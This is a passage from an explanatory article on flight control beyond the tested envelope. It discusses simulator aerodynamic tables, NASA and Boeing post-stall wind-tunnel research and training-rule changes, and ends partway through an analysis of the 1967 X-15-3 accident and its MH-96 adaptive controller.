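# Learned flight control outside the tested flight envelope

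## Flight envelopes, aircraft models and learned controllers

Learned flight control means flying an aircraft with a trained function, usually a neural network, instead of a control law that engineers wrote by hand. The function, called a policy, receives measurements such as airspeed, attitude and rate of rotation, and returns commands. Engineers do most of the training in a simulator because a policy that starts out with random commands crashes constantly.

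An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, angles, rates and loads at which its designers intend it to fly. A gust, a failure or a pilot's mistake can push the aircraft outside this range. The simulator's model of the aircraft there is often based on few measurements or none, so a policy trained on that model learns from something close to a guess.

Accident statisticians classify many of the resulting crashes as "loss of control in flight". Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 31 fatal accidents for 2016 to 2025. Six were losses of control, which account for 428 of the 1,115 deaths on board, or 38%. Single-year figures are too small to be reliable. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, which had happened only once before, in 2020. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s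 progress and its most urgent challenge*, an article from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, attributes nearly a third of 2025's fatal accidents in the agency's high-risk categories to loss of control. The two bodies count different sets of accidents. Sources also differ on how to treat the year's worst crash, the Air India crash of June 2025. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) places it under "Other End State", while Boeing left it out as undetermined.

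### Stall, departure and spin

Angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and the aircraft's longitudinal axis, seen from the side. It can differ from the nose's angle above the horizon. An aircraft that keeps its nose level while descending along a path 20 degrees below the horizon has an angle of attack of 20 degrees. Sideslip is the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the left or right of the nose, seen from above.

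Lift grows roughly in proportion to angle of attack up to a critical angle, around 15 degrees on many light aeroplanes. Beyond that angle, the air separates from the upper surface of the wing and the wing loses lift. This is a stall, and it can happen at any speed and in any attitude.

A stall by itself is often mild. It becomes a problem when the separated air acts unevenly on the aircraft, so that one wing drops or the nose swings sideways without any command from the pilot. This uncommanded motion away from controlled flight is called a departure. Some departures die out, and others settle into a spin, in which the aircraft descends in a tight helix. One wing is more deeply stalled than the other, and this difference keeps the aircraft rotating. Airliners can also reach angles of attack past the stall. *Practical Application of a Subscale Transport Aircraft for Flight Research* (Cunningham,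 Foster and colleagues) describes loss-of-control accidents in which such angles, along with steep pitch and bank attitudes, can make recovery extremely difficult.

### The pitch equation and its table

A simulator works out how an aircraft moves from the forces on it and from the moments, which are the turning effects of those forces. The moment that raises or lowers the nose is the pitching moment, M:

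M = q̄ × S × c × C_m

Here q̄ is the dynamic pressure (half the air density times the square of the airspeed), S is the wing area, and c is the mean chord, roughly the average distance from the front edge of the wing to the back. These three are easy to measure. The pitching-moment coefficient, C_m, is harder to determine. It is a number without units that represents the effects of the aircraft's shape and the airflow around it. Engineers obtain it from wind-tunnel tests, flight tests and airflow simulations, and store the results in an aerodynamic database of tables or fitted functions that give a coefficient for each flight condition.

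A small jet called the S-2 shows how such a table comes about. It is an off-the-shelf model of a transport aircraft, with a mass of about 22 kilograms and a span of a little over two metres, which NASA's Langley Research Center flew as a stand-in for more expensive scale models. Cunningham and colleagues had no wind-tunnel or computed data for it, so they built its whole aerodynamic model from flight. For pitch, the coefficient had three parts:

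C_m = C_m0(α) + C_mq(α) × (q c / 2V) + C_mδ(α) × δ

Here α is the angle of attack, V is the airspeed, q (without the bar) is the rate at which the nose is rotating, and δ is the deflection of the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that controls pitch. The first term is the base moment at that angle of attack. The second, called damping, usually resists rotation. The third is the effect of the elevator. All three multipliers depend on angle of attack, so in practice each is a column of numbers with one row per angle.

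The team used two kinds of manoeuvre to fill the columns. In the first, the pilot started from steady flight at a low angle of attack, reduced thrust to idle and pulled the stick back to lose speed at a chosen rate until the aircraft stalled, then recovered. This gave the base term, including its irregular behaviour near the stall. In the second, the pilot moved the controls quickly one way and then the other, in pitch, yaw and roll in turn, keeping the angle of attack and the sideslip within about five degrees of their starting values. The team repeated the second manoeuvre at different steady angles of attack and estimated the remaining terms at each. The simulator interpolated linearly between neighbouring entries.

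Small errors in such a table matter a good deal. The S-2 has a wing area of 0.65 square metres, a chord of 0.28 metres and a moment of inertia in pitch of 5.6 kilogram-square-metres. At 30 metres per second near sea level, an error of 0.01 in C_m changes its pitch acceleration by about 10 degrees per second squared. If nothing opposed this, the simulated pitch angle would be wrong by five degrees after one second. In real flight, damping and feedback oppose it, so imperfect tables are good enough for most flying.

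### Four sets of flight conditions

People often use "the envelope" for several things at once, and four of them need separate names.

| Set | A condition belongs to it if | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted (the flight envelope) | the aircraft is meant to fly there | A decision by designers and regulators |
| Tested | the aircraft has flown there and instruments recorded its behaviour | The flight-test record |
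| Modelled | the simulator's aerodynamic data rest on measurement there, not extrapolation | Where the data came from |
| Recoverable | some available control input can bring the aircraft back to normal flight | The airflow, the control surfaces and the height left |

Suppose the S-2 is slow, stalled and sideslipping at 20 degrees. Its load protection function, which keeps the aircraft within its structural limits, might well permit this condition because air loads are small at low speed. The small test movements used to fill the table kept sideslip within about five degrees, so the table has no data near this condition. The simulator will still return a pitching moment, but it will be the same as for zero sideslip because the pitch equation above has no sideslip term. The simulation keeps running outside the modelled envelope without warning. The other three sets don't establish whether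 the elevator and rudder could bring the aircraft back.

The sets overlap differently on other aircraft. The modelled envelope of an airliner usually extends past its tested envelope, because a wind tunnel can hold a model at angles that no one would fly with a crew on board. Airliners have still gone beyond the modelled envelope in accidents. The recoverable set normally extends well past the permitted one, which designers intend as a safety margin. But an aircraft can also be within its permitted speeds and angles and be unable to recover. For example, a stall that loses 500 metres of height is a nuisance at cruising altitude but fatal just after take-off. Anyone who computes a recoverable set uses a model of the aircraft, so the result strictly applies only to the model.

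Airliner designers have mostly responded by trying to keep the aircraft inside the permitted set. Functions that do this are called envelope protection. They might, for instance, refuse a stick command that would take the angle of attack too high. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents for the generation of jets with this protection than for the previous generation. The gap is large, but I expect some of it has other causes, because the newer jets differ in other ways too. Airbus also has an interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of the protected generation's flights in 2025. Envelope protection is less useful once a gust or a failure has already pushed the aircraft outside the permitted set.

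### Control loops

In *Control of Flight*, a 2026 presentation, the Boeing engineer 

Eugene Lavretsky describes flight control as changing the actuation according to sensor measurements and commands from the pilot or guidance system. In this control loop, sensors measure the aircraft's motion, a computer compares it with the command and calculates a correction, and actuators move the control surfaces. The sensors then measure the aircraft's response, and the cycle repeats. Because the loop keeps correcting, the computer does not need a perfect model of the aircraft. For example, if the nose rises more slowly than intended, the next correction is larger.

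Feedback control can increase its correction only until a control surface reaches its maximum deflection or maximum speed of movement. The surface is then in saturation, and the response can't grow with the error. At high angles of attack, a tail surface in the disturbed air behind a stalled wing may produce less moment per degree of deflection, so the computer commands more deflection and reaches the limit sooner.

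Aircraft usually have nested control loops. The inner loop moves the control surfaces to achieve an immediate target, such as a given angle of attack or roll rate. The outer loop sets those targets to make the aircraft climb, turn or follow another aircraft. On the S-2, the pilot was in effect the outer loop, using the stick to command an angle of attack, and the inner loop found the elevator deflection to achieve it.

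The effect of a learned policy's errors depends heavily on whether it replaces the outer or the inner loop. A policy in the outer loop can command a bad manoeuvre, but a conventional inner loop still controls the surfaces and applies whatever limits its engineers built in. A policy in the inner loop moves the surfaces itself, so its errors reach the aircraft directly unless engineers add a separate limiter after it.

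### Learned policies and explicit models

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. For a policy that should hold a commanded angle of attack, the reward at each moment might be higher the smaller the error, with a small deduction for moving the elevator violently. Training then runs roughly as follows:

1. The simulator places the aircraft in some starting condition.
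2. The policy reads the aircraft's state and returns an elevator command.
3. The simulator applies the elevator's limits, looks up the coefficients, computes the moment and advances the motion by a fraction of a second.
4. The simulator issues a reward, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until time runs out or the aircraft crashes.
5. After many such runs, the training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network so that commands which led to more reward become more likely.

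The policy is trained to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and γ is a number slightly below one that gives later rewards a little less weight. A command that lowers the immediate reward can therefore increase this sum if it leads to a better state later, which is how a policy can learn a manoeuvre that nobody specified.

That sum treats reward earned on extrapolated data the same as reward earned on measured data. Suppose the simulator makes the elevator too strong at an angle of attack of 40 degrees. A policy that swings through 40 degrees and relies on the elevator to bring the nose back down will score well, and training will reinforce that behavior. Engineers can vary the coefficients at random from run to run, so that only policies that work on a range of aircraft score well. This helps if the real aircraft lies within that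 range, but choosing the range again takes some knowledge of the aircraft.

Model-based control computes its commands from an explicit model of the aircraft's dynamics. For example, to produce a given pitching moment, the controller can solve the pitch equation for the elevator deflection, using known values for the base term, the damping and the elevator's effect. A method called dynamic inversion does this for the whole aircraft. A more common method, gain scheduling, uses the model mainly during design. As Lavretsky describes it, engineers cover the flight envelope with a dense set of steady flight conditions, write a simplified linear model around each, design a controller for each, and interpolate between the controllers in flight.

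Both approaches depend on aerodynamic data, but an error in the data affects them differently. If the elevator has half the effect that the table gives at some angle of attack, a controller that solves the pitch equation will command too little deflection. Feedback will make up the difference unless the elevator saturates first. Engineers can later find the wrong number, compare it with the flight record and replace it, and some controllers re-estimate such numbers during the flight. A learned policy also reacts to sensor measurements and may cope just as well or better. But the table shaped the policy only through training, and the network has no entry for elevator effectiveness that engineers could look up, so they usually correct the simulator and train again.

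An alternative to better data is to rely less on accurate models. Lavretsky prefers this approach, using controllers with proven margins for error and corrections that adapt in flight. One of his slides reads "More Testing / Wind Tunnel Is Not the Answer". His position carries weight because his methods have flown. But by his own account, the formal proofs hold for simplified models, and engineers then check the controller in a high-fidelity simulation. Past the stall, that simulation's fidelity depends on the same kind of table.

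## The NASA and Boeing airliner tests beyond the stall

In 2001, NASA's Langley Research Center and Boeing began a long series of wind-tunnel tests to find out how an airliner behaves well past the stall. *Dynamics Modeling and Simulation of Large Transport Airplanes in Upset Conditions* (Foster, Cunningham and colleagues, 2005) describes the tests and compares the results with the aerodynamic database of a training simulator. An upset is an unintended excursion beyond what crews meet in normal operation or training, such as a stall or a bank of more than 45 degrees. The team wanted to simulate upsets well enough to train pilots, investigate accidents and design control systems.

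### Why the measurements stop near the stall

NASA and Boeing had first studied past loss-of-control accidents. They concluded that manufacturers don't usually design airliner databases to be accurate in upsets, partly because the rules for certifying simulators required very little outside the normal envelope. The US aviation regulator's guidance, FAA *NSP GB 14-01* (2018), confirms that the earlier stall requirements mostly concerned stall speed. Donaldson, Priest and colleagues, in *Upset Simulation and Training Initiatives for U.S. Navy Commercial Derived Aircraft*, add that the rules contained no stall criteria for roll and yaw, although many departures from controlled flight begin as a roll or a yaw.

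Manufacturers use wind tunnels mainly to develop a design and predict its performance, so they have little reason to test far beyond the stall. With zero sideslip, they typically stop just past it. With sideslip, they stop at about the angle of attack that sets off the stall warning, and they test only as much sideslip as a crosswind landing involves. Flight tests don't supply the missing data, because deliberately making a full-size airliner depart from controlled flight is dangerous, and the loads could exceed what its structure can take. Such departures occasionally happen during certification stalls, mostly when the centre of gravity is far back and the pilot pulls hard and abruptly, but they are too rare to provide a full table of aerodynamic data.

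The table is usually rectangular, with a cell for every combination of the listed angles of attack and sideslip, but the measurements don't fill all the cells. Suppose a table lists nine angles of attack (0 to 40 degrees in steps of five) and four sideslip angles (0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees), which makes 36 cells. If the tunnel team measured up to 20 degrees angle of attack without sideslip and up to 10 degrees with it, they have filled 14 cells. Someone has to supply the other 22 values, for instance by continuing the last measured trend or copying the last measured value. Most of the missing cells are in the corner where both angles are large.

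Real upsets often go beyond the measured range of flight conditions. Engineers on SUPRA, a European project on upset simulation, assessed 27 upset accidents and incidents. They made a preliminary judgement from accident reports that 18 of them would have left the range of validated simulator models even with a prompt and correct recovery.

### Tests at angles of attack up to 85 degrees

The team built models at 3.5% and 5.5% of full size. They measured the forces on the larger one in a tunnel with a 14-by-22-foot test section, first at rest and then while a rig rocked it back and forth. They tested the smaller one in Langley's vertical spin tunnel on a rotary balance, a rig that turns the model at a constant rate about the direction of the airflow, as in a steady spin. The programme covered angles of attack up to 85 degrees and sideslip angles up to 45 degrees either way.

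The airliner stalled at an angle of attack of around 12 degrees. Up to that point it was stable in pitch, so a rise in angle of attack produced a moment that pushed the nose back down. This stability weakened between about 10 and 14 degrees because the outer wing stalled and the changed flow behind it reached the tail. The elevator had some effect at every angle tested, but it became less effective as the angle increased. This was at first because the tail sat in the wing's wake, and at very high angles the air also separated from the tail.

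The stall warning comes at an angle of attack of about 11 degrees, but with the elevator fully nose-up, the aircraft would balance at about 25 degrees. A pilot could therefore reach twice the stall angle in steady flight using only the normal controls. In a simulation built on the tunnel data, pilots got past 40 degrees by combining aggressive control inputs with a rearward centre of gravity and other effects that raise the nose, such as the thrust of engines mounted below the wing.

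At an angle of attack of 30 degrees, the rudder had lost about 66% of the yawing moment it produces at a low angle of attack. Past the stall, the model also had a rolling moment even with zero sideslip, which the controls would have to counter. Foster and colleagues could not fully explain this moment, but suggested that one wing stalls before the other or that uneven flow from the nose travels back along the aircraft.

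### The training simulator's table against the measurements

The team then compared the tunnel data with an existing simulator database representative of one that the FAA had certified for crew training.

| Quantity | Training simulator | Tunnel measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch stability | Extrapolated from 20 to 30 degrees, with a constant pitching moment beyond | Much weaker than in the simulator from 20 to 30 degrees, stronger beyond 30 |
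| Elevator effect | Constant above 20 degrees | Continues to fall, to well below the simulator's value |
| Roll damping | Lacks the large changes past the stall | Varies strongly and becomes destabilising at some angles |

The extrapolation began at an angle of attack of 20 degrees, but the aircraft could reach 25 in steady flight. Between 20 and 30 degrees, the simulated aircraft's tendency to lower its nose was too strong, and so was the effect of its elevator. Both errors make recovery look easier than it is. Instructors call the result negative training, because the pilot practises a response that may not work in the real aircraft. A policy trained on the same table would have the same problem.

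The roll damping error is different in kind because the real effect can change direction. When an aircraft rolls, the descending wing meets the air at a higher angle of attack. Below the stall, this gives the wing more lift and slows the roll. Past the stall, it can reduce lift and make the wing drop faster, which is called autorotation. If the database leaves this out, a roll that would speed up on the real aircraft could die out in the simulator.

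The team replaced mainly the post-stall part of the database and named the result the Enhanced Upset Recovery model. In slow stalls, the simulated airliner's nose swung sideways at an angle of attack of about 25 to 30 degrees, and at higher angles the airliner rolled away. Sometimes it got stuck at about 15 degrees of sideslip, which delayed recovery. These behaviors followed from the measured coefficients and were not programmed in as events.

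The model matched recorded certification stalls much better than the old database did, including their swings in yaw rate. This is good evidence that the model is accurate just past the stall. The evidence is weaker further past the stall, where accident recorders give poor data. Foster and colleagues describe their handling results as preliminary, and their simulation left out how engines behave at extreme angles. A scale model that NASA was preparing to fly past the stall would later provide a better check.

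The US Navy provided another check of the enhanced model more or less by accident. It wanted to simulate stalls of the P-8A, a patrol aircraft derived from the Boeing 737, but had no flight data from stalls. Engineers used the enhanced model, which represented a similar aircraft, and changed its mass properties but not its aerodynamic stability or control effects. When flight data arrived, Donaldson and colleagues found that the simulation had reproduced the uncommanded roll and the general tendency to pitch up. However, the real aircraft pitched up more abruptly, and the simulated one responded too strongly to its spoilers, the wing panels that help it roll. Some mismatch was inevitable because the model represented a different aircraft. Still, a sharper pitch-up matters more to an automatic controller than it might to a pilot learning to recognise a stall.

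### Why more table entries are not enough

Past the stall, the forces on an aircraft depend on how it reached its present angles as well as on the angles themselves. Air takes time to separate from a wing and to reattach, so a wing passing through 15 degrees on the way up can have more lift than the same wing on the way down. Because of this effect, called hysteresis, no single entry for 15 degrees in a table of angles can be right for both cases, even if a bigger test programme measured every cell.

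Engineers can model the delay with a differential equation. In a simple form, the simulator adds a term D to the static coefficient from the table:

C = C_static(α) + D, where τ × dD/dt = τ × d(ΔC)/dt − D

ΔC(α) is roughly the difference between the coefficient before and after the flow adjusts to a new angle, and τ is the time scale of the adjustment. If the angle changes suddenly, D jumps by the change in ΔC and then fades. If the angle changes slowly, D stays near zero and the table is enough. *Final Results of the SUPRA Project* (Fucke, Groen and colleagues, 2012) describes a model with an added differential equation of this general type. The model reproduces the hysteresis loop well, but someone still has to find ΔC and τ from tests with a moving physical model or from computed airflow.

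Some of the variation can't be described so simply. When the NASA rig rocked its model through forty identical cycles at 40 degrees, the rolling moment differed from one cycle to the next. Engineers usually average the cycles, which removes a disturbance that the real aircraft would encounter.

The effect of rotation is also harder to model beyond the stall. The S-2's pitch equation multiplied the rotation rate by a single damping number for each angle of attack. Foster and colleagues found that this kind of linear relation was adequate for the airliner's roll at 4 degrees but failed at 40 degrees, where the moment no longer grew in proportion to the rate. Adding the rate as another dimension of the table multiplies the number of cells. The test rigs also measure different motions, since a rocking rig constantly reverses direction and a rotary balance keeps turning one way. *Aerodynamic Modeling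 for Post-Stall Flight Simulation of a Transport Airplane*, by Abramov, Goman and colleagues, discusses ways to combine the two sets of data. The method developed for fighters predicts steady spins well but fails during the departure that leads to a spin. The paper's own method suits departures better but may be inaccurate in a spin with large oscillations.

In *A Generic T-tail Transport Airplane Simulation for High-Angle-of-Attack Dynamics Modeling Investigations*, Cunningham, Shah and colleagues simulated the same straight-ahead stall with three models of pitch damping, one of which held the damping value constant above the stall-warning angle. The three stalls were nearly identical because damping contributed little to the total pitching moment. The comparison covered only one type of stall and one centre-of-gravity position, so it reveals little about damping in roll. But it suggests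 that this sort of comparison is worth running before paying for more wind-tunnel time.

Model size matters too, because it affects the Reynolds number (air density times speed times length, divided by the air's viscosity). This number is about 0.5 to 1 million in typical stall tests and 20 to 50 million for an airliner in flight. NASA's small models gave too little lift around the stall, but agreed well with flight-based data at higher angles, where most of the flow had already separated. The error could be more serious for autorotation. Abramov and colleagues computed the airflow around a standard airliner wing and fuselage and found that peak autorotation doubled when the Reynolds number rose from 1 million to 32.6 million. Tunnel tests of SUPRA's airliner at 0.6 million had found no autorotation. I doubt that scale explains the whole difference, because the two aircraft had different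 shapes, only the tunnel model had a tail, and the computation gave some autorotation even at the low Reynolds number.

Wide-angle tests also take place mainly at low Mach numbers, far below the speed of sound. At cruising speeds, tunnels cover only a limited range of angles of attack. Fucke and colleagues point to a region of moderate and high Mach numbers where an airliner can stall without exceeding its structural limits, but where there are no tunnel data. SUPRA's engineers had to extend their model into this region from the surrounding measurements. Even with a complete table of low-speed data, modeling a stall at cruise would still depend largely on extrapolation.

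Finally, stalls and departures are hard to repeat, which makes it difficult to check a model against a flight. In NASA's piloted simulations, small differences in how quickly the pilot moved the controls led to quite different motions. Small errors in acceleration also build up, as in the S-2 example, and departures last long enough for them to grow large. Foster and colleagues therefore see more promise in comparing the coefficients directly. They calculate the moments from the accelerations recorded in flight and compare them with the database values for the same angles and rates. This prevents errors from accumulating and lets an engineer see which part of the database needs correcting.

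### Fighters are better measured

Much of this gap is specific to airliners. Fighters reach high angles of attack in air combat, and stall and spin accidents led to decades of research on them. Fighter databases typically include high angles of attack and sideslip, and fighters can be flight tested at those angles because they are built for violent manoeuvres. NASA borrowed its airliner test methods from this work. By 2005, Foster and colleagues thought their enhanced airliner model was approaching the fidelity of fighter simulators.

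The behavior of some aircraft past the stall is well enough understood that how much a designer can trust the simulator depends on the aircraft. But experience with fighters doesn't automatically carry over to airliners. Abramov and colleagues applied two standard fighter formulas for predicting departures to the SUPRA airliner. The formulas predicted departures at angles of attack from about 28 to 50 degrees, but none between 10 and 25 degrees, where an ordinary stall would occur. They leave out autorotation, which matters a good deal in the lower range.

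### Stall-training rules, SUPRA and later computation

After a turboprop airliner stalled and crashed in New York State in February 2009, investigators called for standards for simulators used in full-stall training. A 2010 law required US airlines to provide stall training. The FAA proposed technical requirements in *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2014) and published the final rule on 30 March 2016. Full-stall training in simulators was to begin in 2019.

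*Final Rule 14 CFR part 60 Flight Simulation Training Device* (2016) discusses modelling beyond the stall angle, "type representative" models and evaluation by expert pilots. A representative model has to behave like the type of aircraft but doesn't have to match its measurements exactly. That seems a sensible compromise when there is so little flight data to match. According to an FAA correction to the rule, only simulators qualified for full-stall training need the full-stall capability, and other upset exercises stay within the simulator's validated range.

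SUPRA, which ran from 2009 to 2012, took a similar approach, combining wind-tunnel data with computed airflow to model a generic airliner of about 100 tonnes. Twelve test pilots with experience of real upsets judged its stall behaviour to be quite accurate and acceptable for training. Their approval is some evidence of accuracy, but it wasn't an independent test, because the engineers had used pilots' comments to tune the model. They added an adjustable amount of autorotation, from none, as in the tunnel data, up to the level in the high-Reynolds-number computation. A setting that feels right to an experienced pilot may be enough for a training simulator, but a controller designed on the same model would depend on an autorotation setting that no one had measured.

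Computation can supply some of the missing data, but it is slow. Abramov and colleagues report that one unsteady simulation took about three hours and 45 minutes, and that their shared facility could complete 18 a day. At that rate, a modest grid of 20 angles of attack, nine sideslip angles and six rotation rates would take 60 days for one Mach number and one set of control deflections. Faster computers reduce the time, but the results also need checking. In several cases, the calculation had not fully settled, and the team had to use engineering judgement to get a usable figure.

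Cunningham, Shah and colleagues used computed airflow more sparingly, to correct and check wind tunnel data for an airliner with its horizontal tail on top of the fin. After they tuned the link between the control column and the elevator, their simulation reproduced the angle of attack and pitch attitude from a real stall incident fairly well. To match the bank angle, they also had to shut down the simulated left engine at a time they found by trial and error. The real engine had failed during the incident, and a separate computation showed the stalled wing's wake reaching it. The simulation could not predict this failure because its engine model assumed ideal airflow at the inlet.

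In his 2026 presentation, Lavretsky still lists flight at high angles of attack among the open problems in system identification, the estimation of aircraft models from recorded inputs and responses. He also proposes modeling unsteady air with just three equations, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used to study convection. The equations are driven by the reaction to the aircraft's lift. They generate irregular, gust-like disturbances and can run faster than real time. This could help test whether a controller tolerates disturbed air, but the coefficients of a particular aircraft would still have to come from another source.

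## The X-15 accident of 1967 and its self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. Released from a B-52 bomber, it could climb almost out of the atmosphere and return within minutes. Its control surfaces lost nearly all their effect on the way up and regained it on the way down. To handle these changes, one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, used an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. Adaptive controllers adjust their own parameters or corrections in flight, based on the errors they measure. The X-15-3 broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) notes that this was the only flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive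 control.

### From release to break-up

Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* gives a timeline of the flight to the second. Most of the altitudes and speeds come from *Michael J. Adams*, NASA's short biography of the pilot.

Flight 3-65-97, the aircraft's 65th, was meant to climb to about 250,000 feet (76 kilometres) with several experiments on board. The B-52 released the X-15 at 45,000 feet at 10:30:07. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wing-tip pod began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system until 10:33:53. Adams reported two malfunction lights. From 10:31:40 he rocked the wings for 20 seconds so that a camera could scan the horizon. The wings rocked two or three times as far as planned, and the nose started to drift slowly to the right. Soon afterwards he reported that he had lost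 his pitch and roll dampers, which automatically resist rotation.

The aircraft reached its peak of 266,000 feet (81 kilometres) at about 10:33, with its nose 15 degrees to the right of its path. The drift paused and then resumed, and within 30 seconds the aircraft was descending side-on. The control room had no display of heading, and at 10:33:25 the flight controller told Adams that he was a little high but in "real good shape". The aircraft entered a spin at 230,000 feet and Mach 5, as the air pressure on it rose quickly. Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01, and some of those listening thought he might be exaggerating.

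The X-15 had no spin recovery procedure, and engineers knew nothing about how it behaved in a supersonic spin. Adams held both the control surfaces and the reaction controls against the rotation. The reaction controls are small thrusters that turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for the control surfaces. After three turns, the aircraft stopped spinning at 118,000 feet. NASA credits some combination of his technique and the aircraft's natural stability. By 10:34:30 the X-15 was upside down at Mach 4.7, diving at 40 to 45 degrees.

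The aircraft was still high enough for Adams to roll upright, pull out and land. But at 10:34:37 the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently while it fell at 160,000 feet per minute. It began to break up at 10:34:54, near 65,000 feet and Mach 3.93, under loads of more than 15 times its weight vertically and eight times sideways. NASA places the break-up 10 minutes and 35 seconds after release, which can't be right, because at the stated rate of descent the aircraft would have fallen from 118,000 feet to the ground in about 44 seconds. The timeline's figure of four minutes and 47 seconds fits much better.

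### How the MH-96 set its gain

A controller's gain is the number by which it multiplies an error to get a command. If the nose is rotating 2 degrees per second too slowly and the gain is 3, the controller commands 6 degrees of deflection. The right gain depends on dynamic pressure, because a given deflection produces a moment proportional to that pressure. Based on the stated altitudes and speeds and standard air pressures, dynamic pressure rose about eightfold between the end of the spin and the break-up. The gain should have fallen to roughly an eighth of its earlier value to keep the response the same.

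Instead of relying on gain scheduling, the MH-96 found its gain during the flight. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, reconstructs the method from NASA's published descriptions. In pitch, it worked roughly like this:

1. The controller turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired pitch rate, smoothed over about half a second.
2. It subtracted the rate measured by a gyroscope, multiplied the difference by the current gain and sent the result to the control surfaces.
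3. A filter picked out the part of this command that oscillated at around half a cycle per second, where instability was likely to appear.
4. A gain computer compared the size of that oscillation with a fixed threshold: y = |filtered command| − k_set.
5. When y was negative, the gain computer raised the gain slowly. When y was positive, it lowered the gain quickly. The gain always stayed between a fixed minimum and maximum.

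This works because a feedback loop with any delay starts to oscillate when the gain is too high. Each correction arrives late and carries the aircraft past its target, so the next correction has to go the other way. The first small oscillation therefore marks the highest usable gain at that moment. The controller could find that gain without an aerodynamic table or measurements of altitude or speed.

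The method worked well in ordinary flights. Near the top of the climb, the control surfaces had almost no air to act on, so there was little oscillation and the gain could rise. On the way down, the surfaces regained their effect, small oscillations appeared and the gain fell. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the other two aircraft or higher, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. Engineers also did not have to spend time working out a schedule of gains.

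### What saturation does to a high gain

The method relies on a lower gain reducing oscillation, which may no longer happen once the surfaces saturate. Suppose the controller commands a surface to swing 40 degrees each way at half a cycle per second. The surface would have to reach about 126 degrees per second, but the X-15's surfaces could move at only 26. It would therefore move at full speed in one direction and then the other, up to a quarter of a cycle behind the command. If the gain computer halved the gain, the command would still require 63 degrees per second, and the surface would move almost exactly as before. The gain would have to fall by nearly a factor of five before the surface could keep up.

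Meanwhile, the late movements sustain the oscillation. The result is a limit cycle, an oscillation that neither dies out nor grows without bound because something, such as the surface's maximum speed, fixes its size. The aircraft's motion can still become more violent if the air gets denser, as it did during the dive. According to NASA, the oscillation prevented the gain changer from reducing the gain as the rising dynamic pressure required. The example above is a simplified explanation of how that can happen. It leaves out the filter and the surfaces' limits of travel, which would affect the details.

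Engineers had seen limit cycles on the X-15 before. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) reports one, mainly in roll, at high dynamic pressure during the programme's first 45 flights. Barshi and colleagues add that the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate at or near its maximum gain. But none of the X-15-3's 64 earlier flights had included a hypersonic spin, so nobody had seen how the controller would behave coming out of one.

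The MH-96 was a circuit that adjusted one gain for each axis, and it was not trained on data. A trained network usually keeps its weights fixed in flight, so its gain would not creep up in the same way. The lesson about saturation still applies, because a controller can depend on a relationship that holds in every ordinary flight but fails when the control surfaces reach their limits. For example, if a simulator lets the surfaces move faster than the real ones, a policy trained in it may learn corrections that are too quick for the aircraft. Its commands would then take effect late, much as the MH-96's did.

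### The electrical fault, the displays and the controller

The electrical fault came first, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that it set off the accident. They trace the fault to a management decision. Managers did not consider the probe critical to the flight, so nobody required environmental tests of it. NASA's biography describes the effect on control as slight and the backups as adequate, but Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance. Their view seems better supported, because Adams lost his dampers and someone on the ground noticed unusually large control servo movements while he was rocking the wings.

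The displays help explain why the drift went uncorrected. The main attitude instrument had a normal mode and a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. Adams switched to precision mode at 10:31:34. At 10:33:05 he took direct control of the thrusters with a separate stick on his left, but did not correct the yaw. His inputs suggest that he was reading the instrument as if it were in normal mode. The malfunction light for his flight-data computer had also come on, and he had no reliable backup for the computer at high altitude.

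The original accident board blamed Adams's distraction, his misreading of the display and possible vertigo. It was puzzled that he was unaware of his heading, because the instruments were working accurately. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the design of the displays and on ground control. They found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments, and they think he could very likely have recovered if the ground had ended the mission when the malfunctions became clear. Telemetry became erratic at 10:31:07, almost three minutes before he reported the spin.

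The MH-96 played a larger part in the break-up than in the spin. The spin led to the dive, which the aircraft might well have survived without the final oscillation. Adams was supposed to switch the MH-96 off when he moved to the left stick, and he apparently forgot. Barshi and colleagues think switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation. That makes his omission part of the cause, but a design that depends on this step during a failure gives an overloaded pilot one more thing to remember. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise stress how the electrical, control and instrument failures shaped his decisions.

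### A modern controller on the simulated X-15

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have performed better. Their earlier version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), describes the simulation in detail.

Their simulated aircraft moves freely in all directions. The team used flight tests, wind-tunnel tests and theory to fill tables of its aerodynamic coefficients by Mach number and angle of attack. An outer loop takes the pilot's place and follows a typical high-altitude mission. The inner loop is either a reconstruction of the MH-96 or the new controller. To represent the electrical fault, the team cut the effectiveness of the right-hand pitch and roll surface by 80% at 80 seconds into the flight.

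The new controller starts with conventional gains for ten points along the planned trajectory and adds an adaptive correction. Near each point, the team writes the aircraft's motion as

dx/dt = A x + B Λ sat(δ) + d

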